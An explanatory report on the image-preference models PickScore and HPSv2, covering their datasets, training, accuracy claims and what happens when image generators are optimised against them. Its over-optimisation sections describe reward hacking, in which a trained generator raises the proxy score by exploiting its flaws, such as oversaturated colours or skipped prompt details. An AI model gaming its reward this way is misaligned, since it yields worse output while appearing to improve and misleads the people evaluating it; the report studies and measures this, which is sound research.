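# PickScore and HPSv2: image-preference models as proxies for human taste, and what happens when image generators are optimised against them

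## How human choices become a score, and why optimising a score can go wrong

PickScore and HPSv2, both published in 2023, are models that estimate which of two computer-generated images people will prefer for a given text prompt. PickScore was trained on the choices of people using a public web app, and HPSv2 on those of paid annotators. Each model takes a prompt and an image and returns a number, with a higher number meaning that people are predicted to like the image more. These scores soon became a standard way to rank image generators, and developers then began training generators to score higher. Because the scores only estimate what people want, they can keep rising if this training goes too far, even as the images become garish, look more alike or leave out details specified in the prompt.

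Researchers call this kind of model a preference model, or a reward model when they use it to train a generator. The generator being trained is the policy, and its starting version is the base model. The score is a proxy for the target, which is what people want from the image.

### From noise to an image

Most of these generators are diffusion models or flow models. A diffusion model starts from random noise. A neural network uses the prompt to predict which part of the current picture is noise, the sampler removes a little of it, and this repeats for a few dozen steps until an image is left. A flow model also moves from noise to image in steps, but its network predicts the direction in which to change the picture. A random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt normally gives a different image for each seed. Diversity collapse happens when training destroys that variety and every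 seed leads to nearly the same image or the same style.

The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them, in the form that *Guidance Matters* (2026) gives, as

prediction used = without prompt + ω × (with prompt − without prompt).

At ω = 1 this is the prediction with the prompt. Users usually set ω higher, around 5, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The image then matches the prompt more closely, but at very high settings the colours oversaturate and artefacts appear.

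PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a pair of networks, one that turns images into vectors (long lists of numbers) and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained the pair so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. The CLIP score of an image and a prompt is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.

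A standard CLIP model measures how well an image matches its prompt, and reflects people's taste only incidentally. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 25,205 choices from a Discord channel where users typically picked one image out of four. On 5,000 of these choices, CLIP ranked the user's pick first 32.9% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. Fine-tuning the same model on the other choices raised this to 43.5% and produced HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2.

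### The pairwise model

Preference data say only which image won. To get from there to a score, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If image 1 has score s1 and image 2 has score s2, the probability that a person prefers image 1 is

exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2)).

When two images have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an image's chance to e/(e + 1), or 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

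The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Since annotators compare images made for the same prompt, their choices provide little evidence of whether a score of 22 on one prompt is as good as a 22 on another. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, drew 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score varied by prompt. They argue that pushing every prompt towards the same ceiling is itself a cause of bad images. The formula also accounts for how often people prefer an image but not how strongly, so a 73–27 split over a slightly nicer sky produces the same gap as one over a missing face.

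### Comparing, picking and training

The mildest use of a score is to compare generators by their average score over many prompts. This doesn't optimise anything directly, though developers who use the score to choose settings are already optimising for it a little. On the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", *Guidance Matters* raised the guidance scale of the generator Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 20, and the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 to 32.60 even as the image began to degrade. If these scores use the same scale as the formula above, the over-guided image should be preferred about 76% of the time. PickScore did not rise as steadily over that range. Averages can also be too coarse to distinguish generators. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a later preference model, found that HPSv2 gave identical scores to three different generators, and that PickScore had difficulty separating generators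 of middling quality.

A score can also be used to pick the best of n images for a prompt, without changing the generator. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested this on 398 prompts that asked for particular objects, counts, colours or positions. A single image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was correct 41.2% of the time. Picking the best of 16 by PickScore raised that to 46.5%, slightly less than picking by plain CLIP (47.2%). Always picking a correct image when there was one would have reached 75.6%, so PickScore often gave its highest score to an incorrect image when a correct one was available. The test is a little unfair to a preference model, since it measures only semantic fidelity (how fully and correctly the image shows what the prompt asks for), but fidelity is part of what people want from an image.

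The strongest use of a score is to train the generator on it, changing its weights so that a single draw already scores well. In Bhatnagar's test, one image from a version trained by reinforcement learning was correct 68.0% of the time, though the reward came from an object detector rather than PickScore. Training takes a lot of compute once but adds none per image afterwards, whereas best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much compute for every prompt. Training also gives the optimiser far more room to exploit flaws in the score.

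### Measuring how far the generator has moved

To compare selection with training, researchers measure how far each has moved the output from the base model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each image from the new generator, they divide its probability under that generator by its probability under the base model and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many images, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

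For best-of-n selection there is a neat formula. Rank the base model's possible images by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability of an image at rank u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the images that selection keeps gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. Selection applies mild optimisation pressure, because generating ten times as many images adds little more than two nats.

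Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. If a model can produce only two outputs, with equal probability, the KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is nearly exact when samples almost never repeat, as is normal with images.

In training, the policy maximises the average score minus a penalty of β times its KL from the base model, so a larger β keeps it closer to the base model. Beirami and colleagues also give the ideal solution, which is the base model's probability for each image multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled. With β = 1, scoring one point above another image multiplies an image's relative probability by 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the score almost entirely outweighs the base model's preferences. Nobody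 can compute this KL exactly for a diffusion model, so *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) replaces it with an upper bound that adds up how much the policy's noise predictions differ from the base model's at each step.

Staying close matters because a learned score is reliable mainly on images like those it learned from, as *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) points out. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 250 epochs on an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt. An older method without a KL penalty went wrong, while the paper's new method, with a heavy penalty, raised the aesthetic score and kept the images faithful to their prompts.

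### When more score means worse images

Over-optimisation is training (or selecting) past the point where a higher proxy score means better images, so that the images get worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is a narrower term for raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, for example by saturating the colours because saturation happens to raise the score. The literature does not keep the two terms distinct. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that makes the true objective worse, which is what this report calls over-optimisation.

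The best-known measurement comes from language models, and from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to plot true quality against optimisation pressure, but human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. So they let a large reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labelled pairs of texts, smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For best-of-n selection the gold score followed

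R = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL and R is the gain over the base model. They settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it still held.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, true quality peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero, no better than the base model, at d = 5:

| Images per prompt (n) | KL in nats | d | True gain R |
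|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, anyone selecting among a hundred images gets most of the benefit, and nobody could generate enough images in a lifetime to reach the collapse. Training has no such practical limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The curve for reinforcement learning also had a different shape, R = d(a − b·log d), and both its rise and its fall were spread over a longer stretch of KL. They therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

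Random error in the proxy can make true quality rise more slowly than the score, but it doesn't explain why quality would fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Each point of proxy gained then brings half a point of true quality on average. A fall requires other kinds of error, such as regions where the score is high but the images are bad, and training is good at finding those regions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to the policy continuing to update while the score it trains on stays fixed.

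In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at a given KL, so the effect was about the same as stopping training early. Gao et al. caution that this could depend on their training settings. *PRDP*'s result could mean that the penalty improves the gold score at a given KL or that it only slows training, since a slower run would also look healthier after the same 250 epochs.

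Later work has confirmed and extended the curve, again on language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the pattern with open models, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning form to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. The useful KL budget in this version grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a fit for an image generator. It is fair to expect that true image quality can also rise and then fall, but where it peaks under optimisation against PickScore or HPSv2 is unknown.

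### Catching the problem

Without a curve to say when to stop, researchers have to notice the damage, and they look for it in three places.

Human judges are the closest measure of human taste, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree on matters of taste. When Wu and colleagues asked people to guess which image another user had picked, they were right 42.0% of the time, slightly less often than the fine-tuned model. People agree much more on factual questions. Two of Bhatnagar's labellers, asked whether an image was correct, agreed on 98 of 100 images. Small evaluations can also be inconclusive. Across 398 prompts, Bhatnagar's labellers found the trained model 5.5 points ahead of best-of-16 selection by a vision-language model, but an earlier check on 80 prompts had shown a gap of 1.3 points, with an error range that easily included zero.

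Held-out evaluators, meaning metrics that played no part in training, take little effort to run and can work well. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone. After 400 steps the CLIP score had risen 7.27% and the HPS score had fallen 2.78%, a clear warning that optimisation was going wrong. But evaluators miss some of the same flaws as the reward and as each other. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts such as duplicated limbs. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward, another preference model, did so in 68%, and a widely used aesthetic score in 42%. A generator could fill its images with such artefacts, and all three metrics might fail to detect them.

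The choice of evaluator can even determine the result. On the same images where people saw that 5.5-point lead, an object detector resembling the training reward measured a lead of 10.8 points, and a vision-language model resembling the picker measured none. The vision-language model rejected most wrong images from the trained model but accepted 34.7% of the wrong images that selection had kept, because selection had favoured the mistakes such models overlook. Accuracy on random images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on optimised ones. In an extreme case from *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), ImageReward both picked and judged the images, and the measured improvement was 270%.

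Diversity measures test for collapse directly. The Vendi Score, which Rawal and colleagues use, compares all the images in a set and returns roughly the number of distinct ones, from 1 if they are identical to n if all n differ. The score depends on which network compares the images. *WTF?!* (2026) trained a generator at several reward strengths. A fourfold increase in strength raised HPSv2 by 0.023 and lowered two diversity measures by 0.022 and 0.013. These drops don't show whether a viewer would notice the difference. Lower diversity isn't always bad, since a generator that stops drawing malformed hands also loses some variety.

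## PickScore: a score learned from the choices of 4,375 users

Companies that run image generators can record which pictures their customers prefer, but in early 2023 outside researchers had no large public collection of such choices. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, a dataset of the same name. The team, from Tel Aviv University and Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), built a web app for generating images, collected its users' choices, and trained PickScore on them.

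### How the app collected choices

A user typed a prompt, and the app showed two images made from it. The user picked the better one or declared a tie. After a pick, the app replaced the losing image with a new one, and the comparisons continued until the user edited or cleared the prompt. Each comparison became one example, with the prompt, the two images and the user's judgment. The team also tested showing four images, and two images without the option of a tie, but two images with ties held users' interest best and produced the most agreement between raters.

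This design yields many examples per prompt, but they overlap. A strong image stays on screen and can win ten comparisons in a row, and those ten examples probably tell us less about taste than ten entirely new pairs would. Ties are also ambiguous, since a user could declare one between two good images or two bad ones.

The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, at a range of guidance scales. PickScore's training data contain no images from later generators, although developers now use the score to judge and train them.

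The team recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and avoided paid annotators. Someone who writes a prompt usually wants a particular picture, whereas a paid annotator has to guess what the writer wanted. Open recruitment risked abuse, so users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the app blocked prompts containing phrases from a list of unsafe terms. Each user could make at most 1,000 comparisons, a limit the team raised from time to time. The team also banned people who generated pornographic or similar content, ran several copies of the app at once or clicked implausibly fast.

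By the time of the paper, the team had gathered 968,965 choices from 6,394 users. The experiments use an earlier, filtered snapshot with 583,747 training examples, covering 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users. That is about 133 choices per user and 16 per prompt. The team set aside 1,000 other prompts, each from a different user and with one example, and split them evenly between validation and testing. It removed these prompts from the training data, but apparently not the same users' choices on other prompts. The test therefore measures how well PickScore handles new prompts, and is less informative about new users.

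### What the data over-represent

Some prompts in Pick-a-Pic appear far more often than others. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), the paper that introduced HPSv2, 34.9% of the examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times, though those prompts make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. The app encourages this repetition because it keeps generating new images until the user changes the prompt.

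The users also liked high guidance. When both images came from the same version of Stable Diffusion XL, one made at a guidance scale of 9 usually beat one made at 3. Kirstain and colleagues say that larger scales tend to give more vivid images, which people typically prefer. A model trained on these choices should learn to favour vividness, but perhaps only up to a point. In the guidance tests in *Guidance Matters*, every metric except PickScore and an aesthetic score favoured larger scales throughout. PickScore may have been an exception because Pick-a-Pic's users saw some over-guided images and rejected them.

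A more serious problem is sexual content. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) drew ten random samples of 1,000 training examples from the first release and kept the image that the user had preferred in each example. They used an object detector to see which labels occurred together in these images, and found pornography, sexualised images of women, girls and children, and child sexual abuse material. Many of the prompts contained nothing sexual ("Japanese redhead woman" produced a naked figure), so a filter that searches prompts for forbidden phrases can't catch these images.

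The skew seems to carry over to generators trained on the score. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that fine-tuning on PickScore produced more sexual or otherwise unsafe images than fine-tuning on HPSv2, even for innocuous prompts, though the images were also more attractive. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) repeats the warning.

Abdel Magid and colleagues reported their findings to the dataset's creators, who responded promptly and took the dataset offline. By then, a larger second release, v2, already existed. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) puts its training set at 959,040 pairs, while *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs across 58,960 prompts. The smaller figure probably leaves out ties, which would then make up about 11% of the data. It is unclear whether the original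 pages still offer either release, but researchers continue to use both. *FestDPO* used v2 in September 2026, and a month later *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the first release, whose anonymous user IDs let researchers study individual tastes.

### From choices to a score

PickScore keeps CLIP's two networks, E_txt for the prompt x and E_img for the image y, and the score is

s(x, y) = T · (E_txt(x) · E_img(y)).

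The product in brackets is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. T, a number that CLIP learns during its own training, sets the scale of the scores. OpenAI capped it at 100 in the original CLIP. At that value, a cosine of 0.21 gives a score of 21, and a one-point lead means a difference of 0.01 in the cosine.

The two networks work separately, one on the prompt and the other on the image. The image network produces the same vector whatever the prompt is, so everything in the picture that might matter for some prompt has to fit into that one vector. This separation makes the score quick to compute but makes fine details of a prompt hard to check.

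Training compares the model's prediction with the user's verdict. The verdict becomes a pair of target probabilities, (1, 0) if the user picked the first image, (0, 1) if the user picked the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The model's own probabilities, q1 and q2, come from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the KL divergence between the two pairs,

loss = p1 · log(p1/q1) + p2 · log(p2/q2),

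where a term with p = 0 counts as zero.

Suppose the images score 21 and 20, so that the model gives the first a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.31 if the user picked the first image, 1.31 if they picked the second, and 0.12 if they declared a tie. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, because the loss is zero only when they are equal. This lets the team use all its data, but the model learns the same thing from a tie between two bad images as from a tie between two good ones.

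To stop a few popular prompts from dominating, the team weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears in the dataset. A prompt with 200 comparisons counts about as much in total as a prompt with one. If the proportions that *Human Preference Score v2* reports also hold for the training snapshot, this cuts the influence of the heavily repeated prompts from about 35% to about 5%. The dataset itself is unweighted, so developers who train a generator directly on Pick-a-Pic have to correct for repeated prompts themselves.

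The team started from CLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP, and trained it for 4,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. This took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs and covered 512,000 examples, less than one pass through the data. The team measured accuracy on the validation set every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version. It did not search for better training settings, so the same data could perhaps have produced a somewhat more accurate model.

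### Is PickScore "superhuman"?

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman at predicting users' choices. They base this claim on the 500 test examples, scored by a rule that allows for ties. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's verdict, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. A model predicts a tie when its two probabilities differ by less than a threshold, which the team tuned for each model on the validation set.

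| Judge | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 56.8% |
| Aesthetic score that ignores the prompt | 56.8% |
| CLIP-H before fine-tuning | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| Human annotators | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Chance is above 50% because of the half points. A model that predicted a tie for every pair would get half a point when the user had picked a winner and a full point when the user had declared a tie. If 68 of the 500 verdicts were ties, it would score exactly 56.8%. The number 68 is a guess, but it would explain why random guessing and the aesthetic score got the same result, since tuning the threshold would have led both to predict a tie every time.

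PickScore's lead over the annotators could be due to chance, since it is only 2.5 points, or about a dozen of the 500 test pairs. With that many pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. The error on the gap could be smaller because the model and the annotators judged the same pairs, but even if exactly one of them was right on only a tenth of the pairs, it would still be nearly 3 points. The paper gives PickScore's accuracy as 70.5 ± 0.142, but that margin reflects differences between three training runs, not the choice of test pairs. PickScore's lead of almost 10 points over CLIP-H is much too large to be due to chance.

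The annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, were also at a disadvantage because they knew only the prompt, not what else the user wanted. A user who typed "portrait of a knight" might have wanted a grim old man or a book cover, and the annotators couldn't tell which. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this, and define superhuman performance as beating a person who lacks that context. PickScore lacked it too, but had learned from more than half a million choices by the same community of users. It also used a tuned threshold to declare ties, while the annotators used their own judgement.

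*Human Preference Score v2* tested PickScore on two sets of choices made by other people, and measured how often individual people agreed with those choices. PickScore matched the recorded choice 62.9% of the time on one set, compared with 65.3% for people, and 79.8% of the time on the other, compared with 78.1% for people. On these sets, PickScore predicted a stranger's choice about as well as another stranger did. That is still useful, because the model can judge thousands of images in the time a person needs for a handful.

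Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic has not risen much since. *HPSv3*, built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, reached 72.8% in 2025. Much of the remaining error may come from users' intentions and passing moods, which no model could infer from a prompt and two pictures.

### Ranking generators

Developers mostly want to know which generator people prefer overall. A score that is unreliable on single pairs can still identify that generator, because random errors average out. To test this, Kirstain and colleagues took about 14,000 user choices on the test prompts. The images came from four families of generators at various guidance scales, 45 settings in all. The team used the choices to compute an Elo rating for each setting. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a win raises the winner's rating, and raises it more if the opponent was rated higher. The team then recomputed the ratings using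 each metric's scores instead of the users' choices.

The Elo ratings from PickScore had a correlation of 0.790 with those from real users, compared with 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, so these are averages over 50 random orders, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.09. This is better evidence for PickScore than the accuracy test, because it uses many more choices, made by people judging images from their own prompts. But the 45 settings came from the same generators as the training data and often differed only in guidance scale. A model that had learned which guidance scales the users liked would do fairly well, and might do worse on a generator with a new style.

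A second test compared PickScore with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), then the standard metric for image generators. To compute FID, researchers pass a set of generated images and a set of real photographs through an image-recognition network and compare the mean and covariance of the resulting vectors. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. FID doesn't use the prompts, and it scores a whole set, so it can't rate a single image.

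The team chose conditions that should have suited FID. They took 100 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Three generators each made an image for every caption at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9, and annotators ranked the nine images for each caption. The settings' win rates under PickScore correlated with their win rates among the annotators at 0.917. For FID the correlation was −0.900, so it tended to favour the settings that people liked least.

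FID's correlation with people's rankings was negative, though one would expect it to be near zero because FID ignores the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that guidance is the reason. High guidance makes images more vivid, which pleases people but takes the images further from ordinary photographs. If they are right, the same effect also helped PickScore. With only nine settings to rank, simply placing those with higher guidance first might have scored well too. The experiment is strong evidence against ranking generators by FID, but weaker evidence that PickScore's finer judgements are accurate.

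### Picking the best of 100

The team also used PickScore to choose images. For each of 100 test prompts, they generated 100 images with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 by combining five random seeds with 20 prompt templates. One template left the prompt as it was, and others added phrases such as "award-winning, professional, highly detailed". Annotators then compared the image with the highest PickScore in each set of 100 with an image chosen in some other way.

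| PickScore's choice against | Preferred |
|---|---|
| An ordinary image (plain prompt, random seed) | 71.4% |
| A random image from the 100 | 82.0% |
| The choice of CLIP-H | 71.3% |
| The choice of the aesthetic score | 85.1% |

With 100 prompts, these percentages have a margin of error of up to about nine points, so PickScore has a clear advantage of uncertain size. The first two rows suggest that the added phrases made images worse on average, because PickScore's choice beat a random image from the full set more often than it beat an image from the plain prompt. PickScore therefore had to reject images from bad templates to improve on the ordinary output.

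The aesthetic score's poor result is a small example of over-optimisation. The score ignores the prompt, so the highest-scoring of 100 images is likely to match the prompt less well, and some of the templates made this easy. PickScore's choice matched the prompt better than the aesthetic score's choice in 90.5% of cases, as measured by CLIP-H. It also had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP-H's choice for 68.5% of prompts. PickScore thus balanced aesthetics with matching the prompt, and people liked the results.

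Choosing among 100 images is still mild optimisation. The annotators also judged only which image they preferred, not whether it was correct. This helps explain why their verdict differs from the result of Bhatnagar's later experiment, in which PickScore was slightly worse than plain CLIP at picking images with the right objects, counts and positions.

### Beauty and faithfulness

Kirstain and colleagues examined validation examples where PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed and noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) goes further, concluding that in practice PickScore tracks aesthetic appeal far more than fine-grained fidelity. It attributes this to users giving open-ended verdicts without being told to check the image against the prompt, and to CLIP's separate text and image networks, which handle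 combinations of objects and attributes poorly.

The training objective may be a third cause. In every comparison used to train PickScore, both images came from the same prompt. The model never had to distinguish an image of a panda scientist from one of a melting ice cream, the kind of task CLIP was originally trained on. When both images show roughly what the user asked for, the choice depends on which one looks better.

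Kirstain and colleagues also tried training the model to score the preferred image above both the rejected image and the images from all the other examples in the batch (in-batch negatives). With 128 examples per batch, that would mean 255 comparison images instead of one, nearly all made for other prompts. The team expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy on the test set was 65.2%, against 70.5% for the simpler objective, and they dropped the idea. Most of the added images may have been easy to reject, so that training depended less on the close choices users actually made.

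It is an inference, and not something the team measured, that dropping the in-batch negatives cost PickScore some semantic fidelity. The accuracy test could not have revealed such a cost, because its pairs also share a prompt. Tests of how well various scores match images to text give some indirect evidence. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) lists results for PickScore and for CLIP-L, a smaller CLIP than the one PickScore started from:

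| Test of prompt match | CLIP-L | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| EqBen | 25.0 | 23.6 |
| COCO-T2I | 63.7 | 61.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| EditBench | 60.6 | 64.3 |
| TIFA160 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| GenAI-Bench | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| DrawBench | 49.1 | 72.3 |

Higher is better in every row, though the rows use different measures. PickScore is behind on four tests and ahead on the other four, by a wide margin on DrawBench. The Pick-a-Pic row is hard to reconcile with Kirstain and colleagues' own results, in which CLIP-H was almost 10 points behind PickScore, so it probably uses different pairs or labels. The table gives no sign that training on preferences ruined CLIP's ability to judge whether an image matches its prompt. On some tests the training seems to have improved that ability, which makes sense if people often rejected images that left out something the prompt asked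 for.

Both models do badly on Winoground, the hardest test. Each item has two images and two captions that are easy to confuse, and a scorer gets credit only for matching all of them correctly. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, report that random guessing scores 16.7% and people score 85.5%. PickScore's 6.8% is below chance, which can happen when a scorer ranks the same picture first for both captions. CLIP-L does about as badly without any training on preferences, so most of the problem probably comes from CLIP itself. Lin and colleagues note that CLIP's text network tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, so it has trouble distinguishing "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse".

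The comparison with CLIP-L can't show how much the choice of objective hurt performance, because the two models differ in size as well as in training. A better test would compare PickScore, CLIP-H and the version trained with in-batch negatives on the same benchmarks. Kirstain and colleagues report only that the last version was 65.2% accurate at predicting users' choices.

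## HPSv2: a score learned from 57 paid annotators

HPSv2 was trained on image rankings from 57 paid annotators. They ranked images for prompts that other people had written, whereas PickScore's training data came from people judging images made for their own prompts. The HPSv2 annotators also followed a guide on what should count, which makes their judgements more uniform but means that HPSv2 is trained partly to match the guide's criteria for a good image.

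### The forerunner

Wu and colleagues also trained the first version, HPS, on volunteers' choices, which they collected from 2,659 Discord users. All the images came from Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned the later layers of a CLIP model on these choices and defined the score as 100 times the cosine between the image and prompt vectors.

HPS carried over reasonably well to a second generator. On 398 pairs, each with one image from Stable Diffusion and one from OpenAI's DALL·E, HPS matched people's preferences 61.5% of the time and CLIP 56.8%, while people agreed with each other 63.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also plotted HPS against the CLIP score and found that HPS gave more weight to aesthetic quality and less to a direct match with the prompt. They compared this to the "alignment tax", in which language models can lose other abilities when developers train them on human feedback.

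The HPS researchers used the score to improve a generator. They scored a large collection of Stable Diffusion images, added "Weird image." to the start of the prompts for low-scoring ones, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on them. When generating, they steered the model away from that phrase. For 72 of 100 prompts, most of the five judges preferred the adapted model's image. HPS was used only once, to sort the training images, so the generator could not learn to exploit flaws in the score through repeated feedback.

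### Plainer prompts and more generators

HPSv2 has seven authors, including all five from HPS, and describes two faults in the existing datasets. The images came from one family of models, so a score trained on them might not work on images from other families. The prompts were also full of style words. One prompt in the HPS paper asks for a portrait of a video-game character, then adds "trending in artstation, studio quality, smooth render" and the names of several artists. Such words make many images look more alike, and an annotator can hardly tell whether an image matches "trending in artstation".

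The new dataset, HPD v2, takes its prompts from DiffusionDB, a log of what Stable Diffusion users typed, and from COCO's photo captions. ChatGPT rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts to remove the style words, which made them easier for a stranger to judge but less like what people type. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageReward* that, for prompts from the same log, annotators' ratings generally rose with the share of phrases like "8k" and "highly detailed" in the prompt. HPSv2 was therefore trained on plainer prompts, and probably plainer images, than those it often has to score.

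The images came from nine generators, plus real photographs from COCO. But the project's repository, *HPS v2* (2023), lists how many images each source supplied, and the counts are very uneven:

| Source | Images |
|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 101,869 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 101,869 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 101,869 |
| CogView2 | 73,697 |
| COCO photographs | 28,272 |
| Five older or smaller generators | 400 each |

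The CogView2 images and the photographs total 101,969, almost the same as the count in each of the first three rows. So a typical training group seems to have held one image each from DALL·E 2 and the two versions of Stable Diffusion, plus either a CogView2 image or a photograph. The five generators with 400 images each probably appear only in the test set. If so, the generated images in HPSv2's training data would come from four generators, all released in 2022, and the training comparisons would rarely or never pair two images from the same generator.

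### Where 798,090 choices come from

For the training data, an annotator ranked four images made from the same prompt from best to worst. Four images make six pairs, so 107,515 groups give 645,090 pairs. The six choices in a group aren't independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

The test set has 15,300 pairs, each judged by ten people, for another 153,000 choices. The number of pairs is consistent with 400 prompts, 300 with one image from each of the nine generators (36 pairs per prompt) and 100 with a photograph as well (45 pairs per prompt). Each training group apparently has only one person's ranking, so that person's errors and quirks end up in the training labels. These partly average out across many groups, but biases the annotators share do not.

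The 57 annotators made about 14,000 choices each on average, compared with about 133 per user in Pick-a-Pic. This makes HPD v2 a narrower sample of human taste, although it is the larger dataset. It has about 107,000 prompts for 430,000 images, or about four images per prompt, so on average it avoids Pick-a-Pic's heavy repetition of popular prompts. The supplement to *HPSv3* reports that HPD v2, like its rivals, often ties more than 100 images to a single prompt, but given the average of four, such prompts must be a small minority.

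### The annotation rule

Under the guide, annotators were to consider both how good an image looked and how well it matched the prompt. If one image looked clearly better, they were to rank it higher, even if the other matched the prompt better. They were to rank by prompt match only when the images looked about equally good.

The HPSv2 team uses the example prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". Under the rule, a good-looking cat with no horns ranks above an ugly or badly drawn cat with two. If both cats look about equally good, the one with horns ranks higher. Someone who had typed the prompt might well disagree with the first ranking, because they presumably wanted the horns.

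*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of biases in these models, describes the rule in the same way, with image quality taking precedence over the match to the prompt. Other teams have been less strict:

- Xu and colleagues' guide for ImageReward also generally puts fidelity (by which they mean a realistic, well-made image) and harmlessness above the match to the prompt. But an image that clearly matches better can win if it is only slightly worse in those respects.
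- *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reused HPSv2's guide and softened it. The better-looking image wins only if the other one matches the prompt just slightly better.
- *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) avoided the problem by collecting separate choices for aesthetics, semantic alignment, detail and overall preference.

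HPD v2 keeps only the ranking, so nobody can use the data to tell whether annotators preferred an image for its looks or its content, or to reweight the two later.

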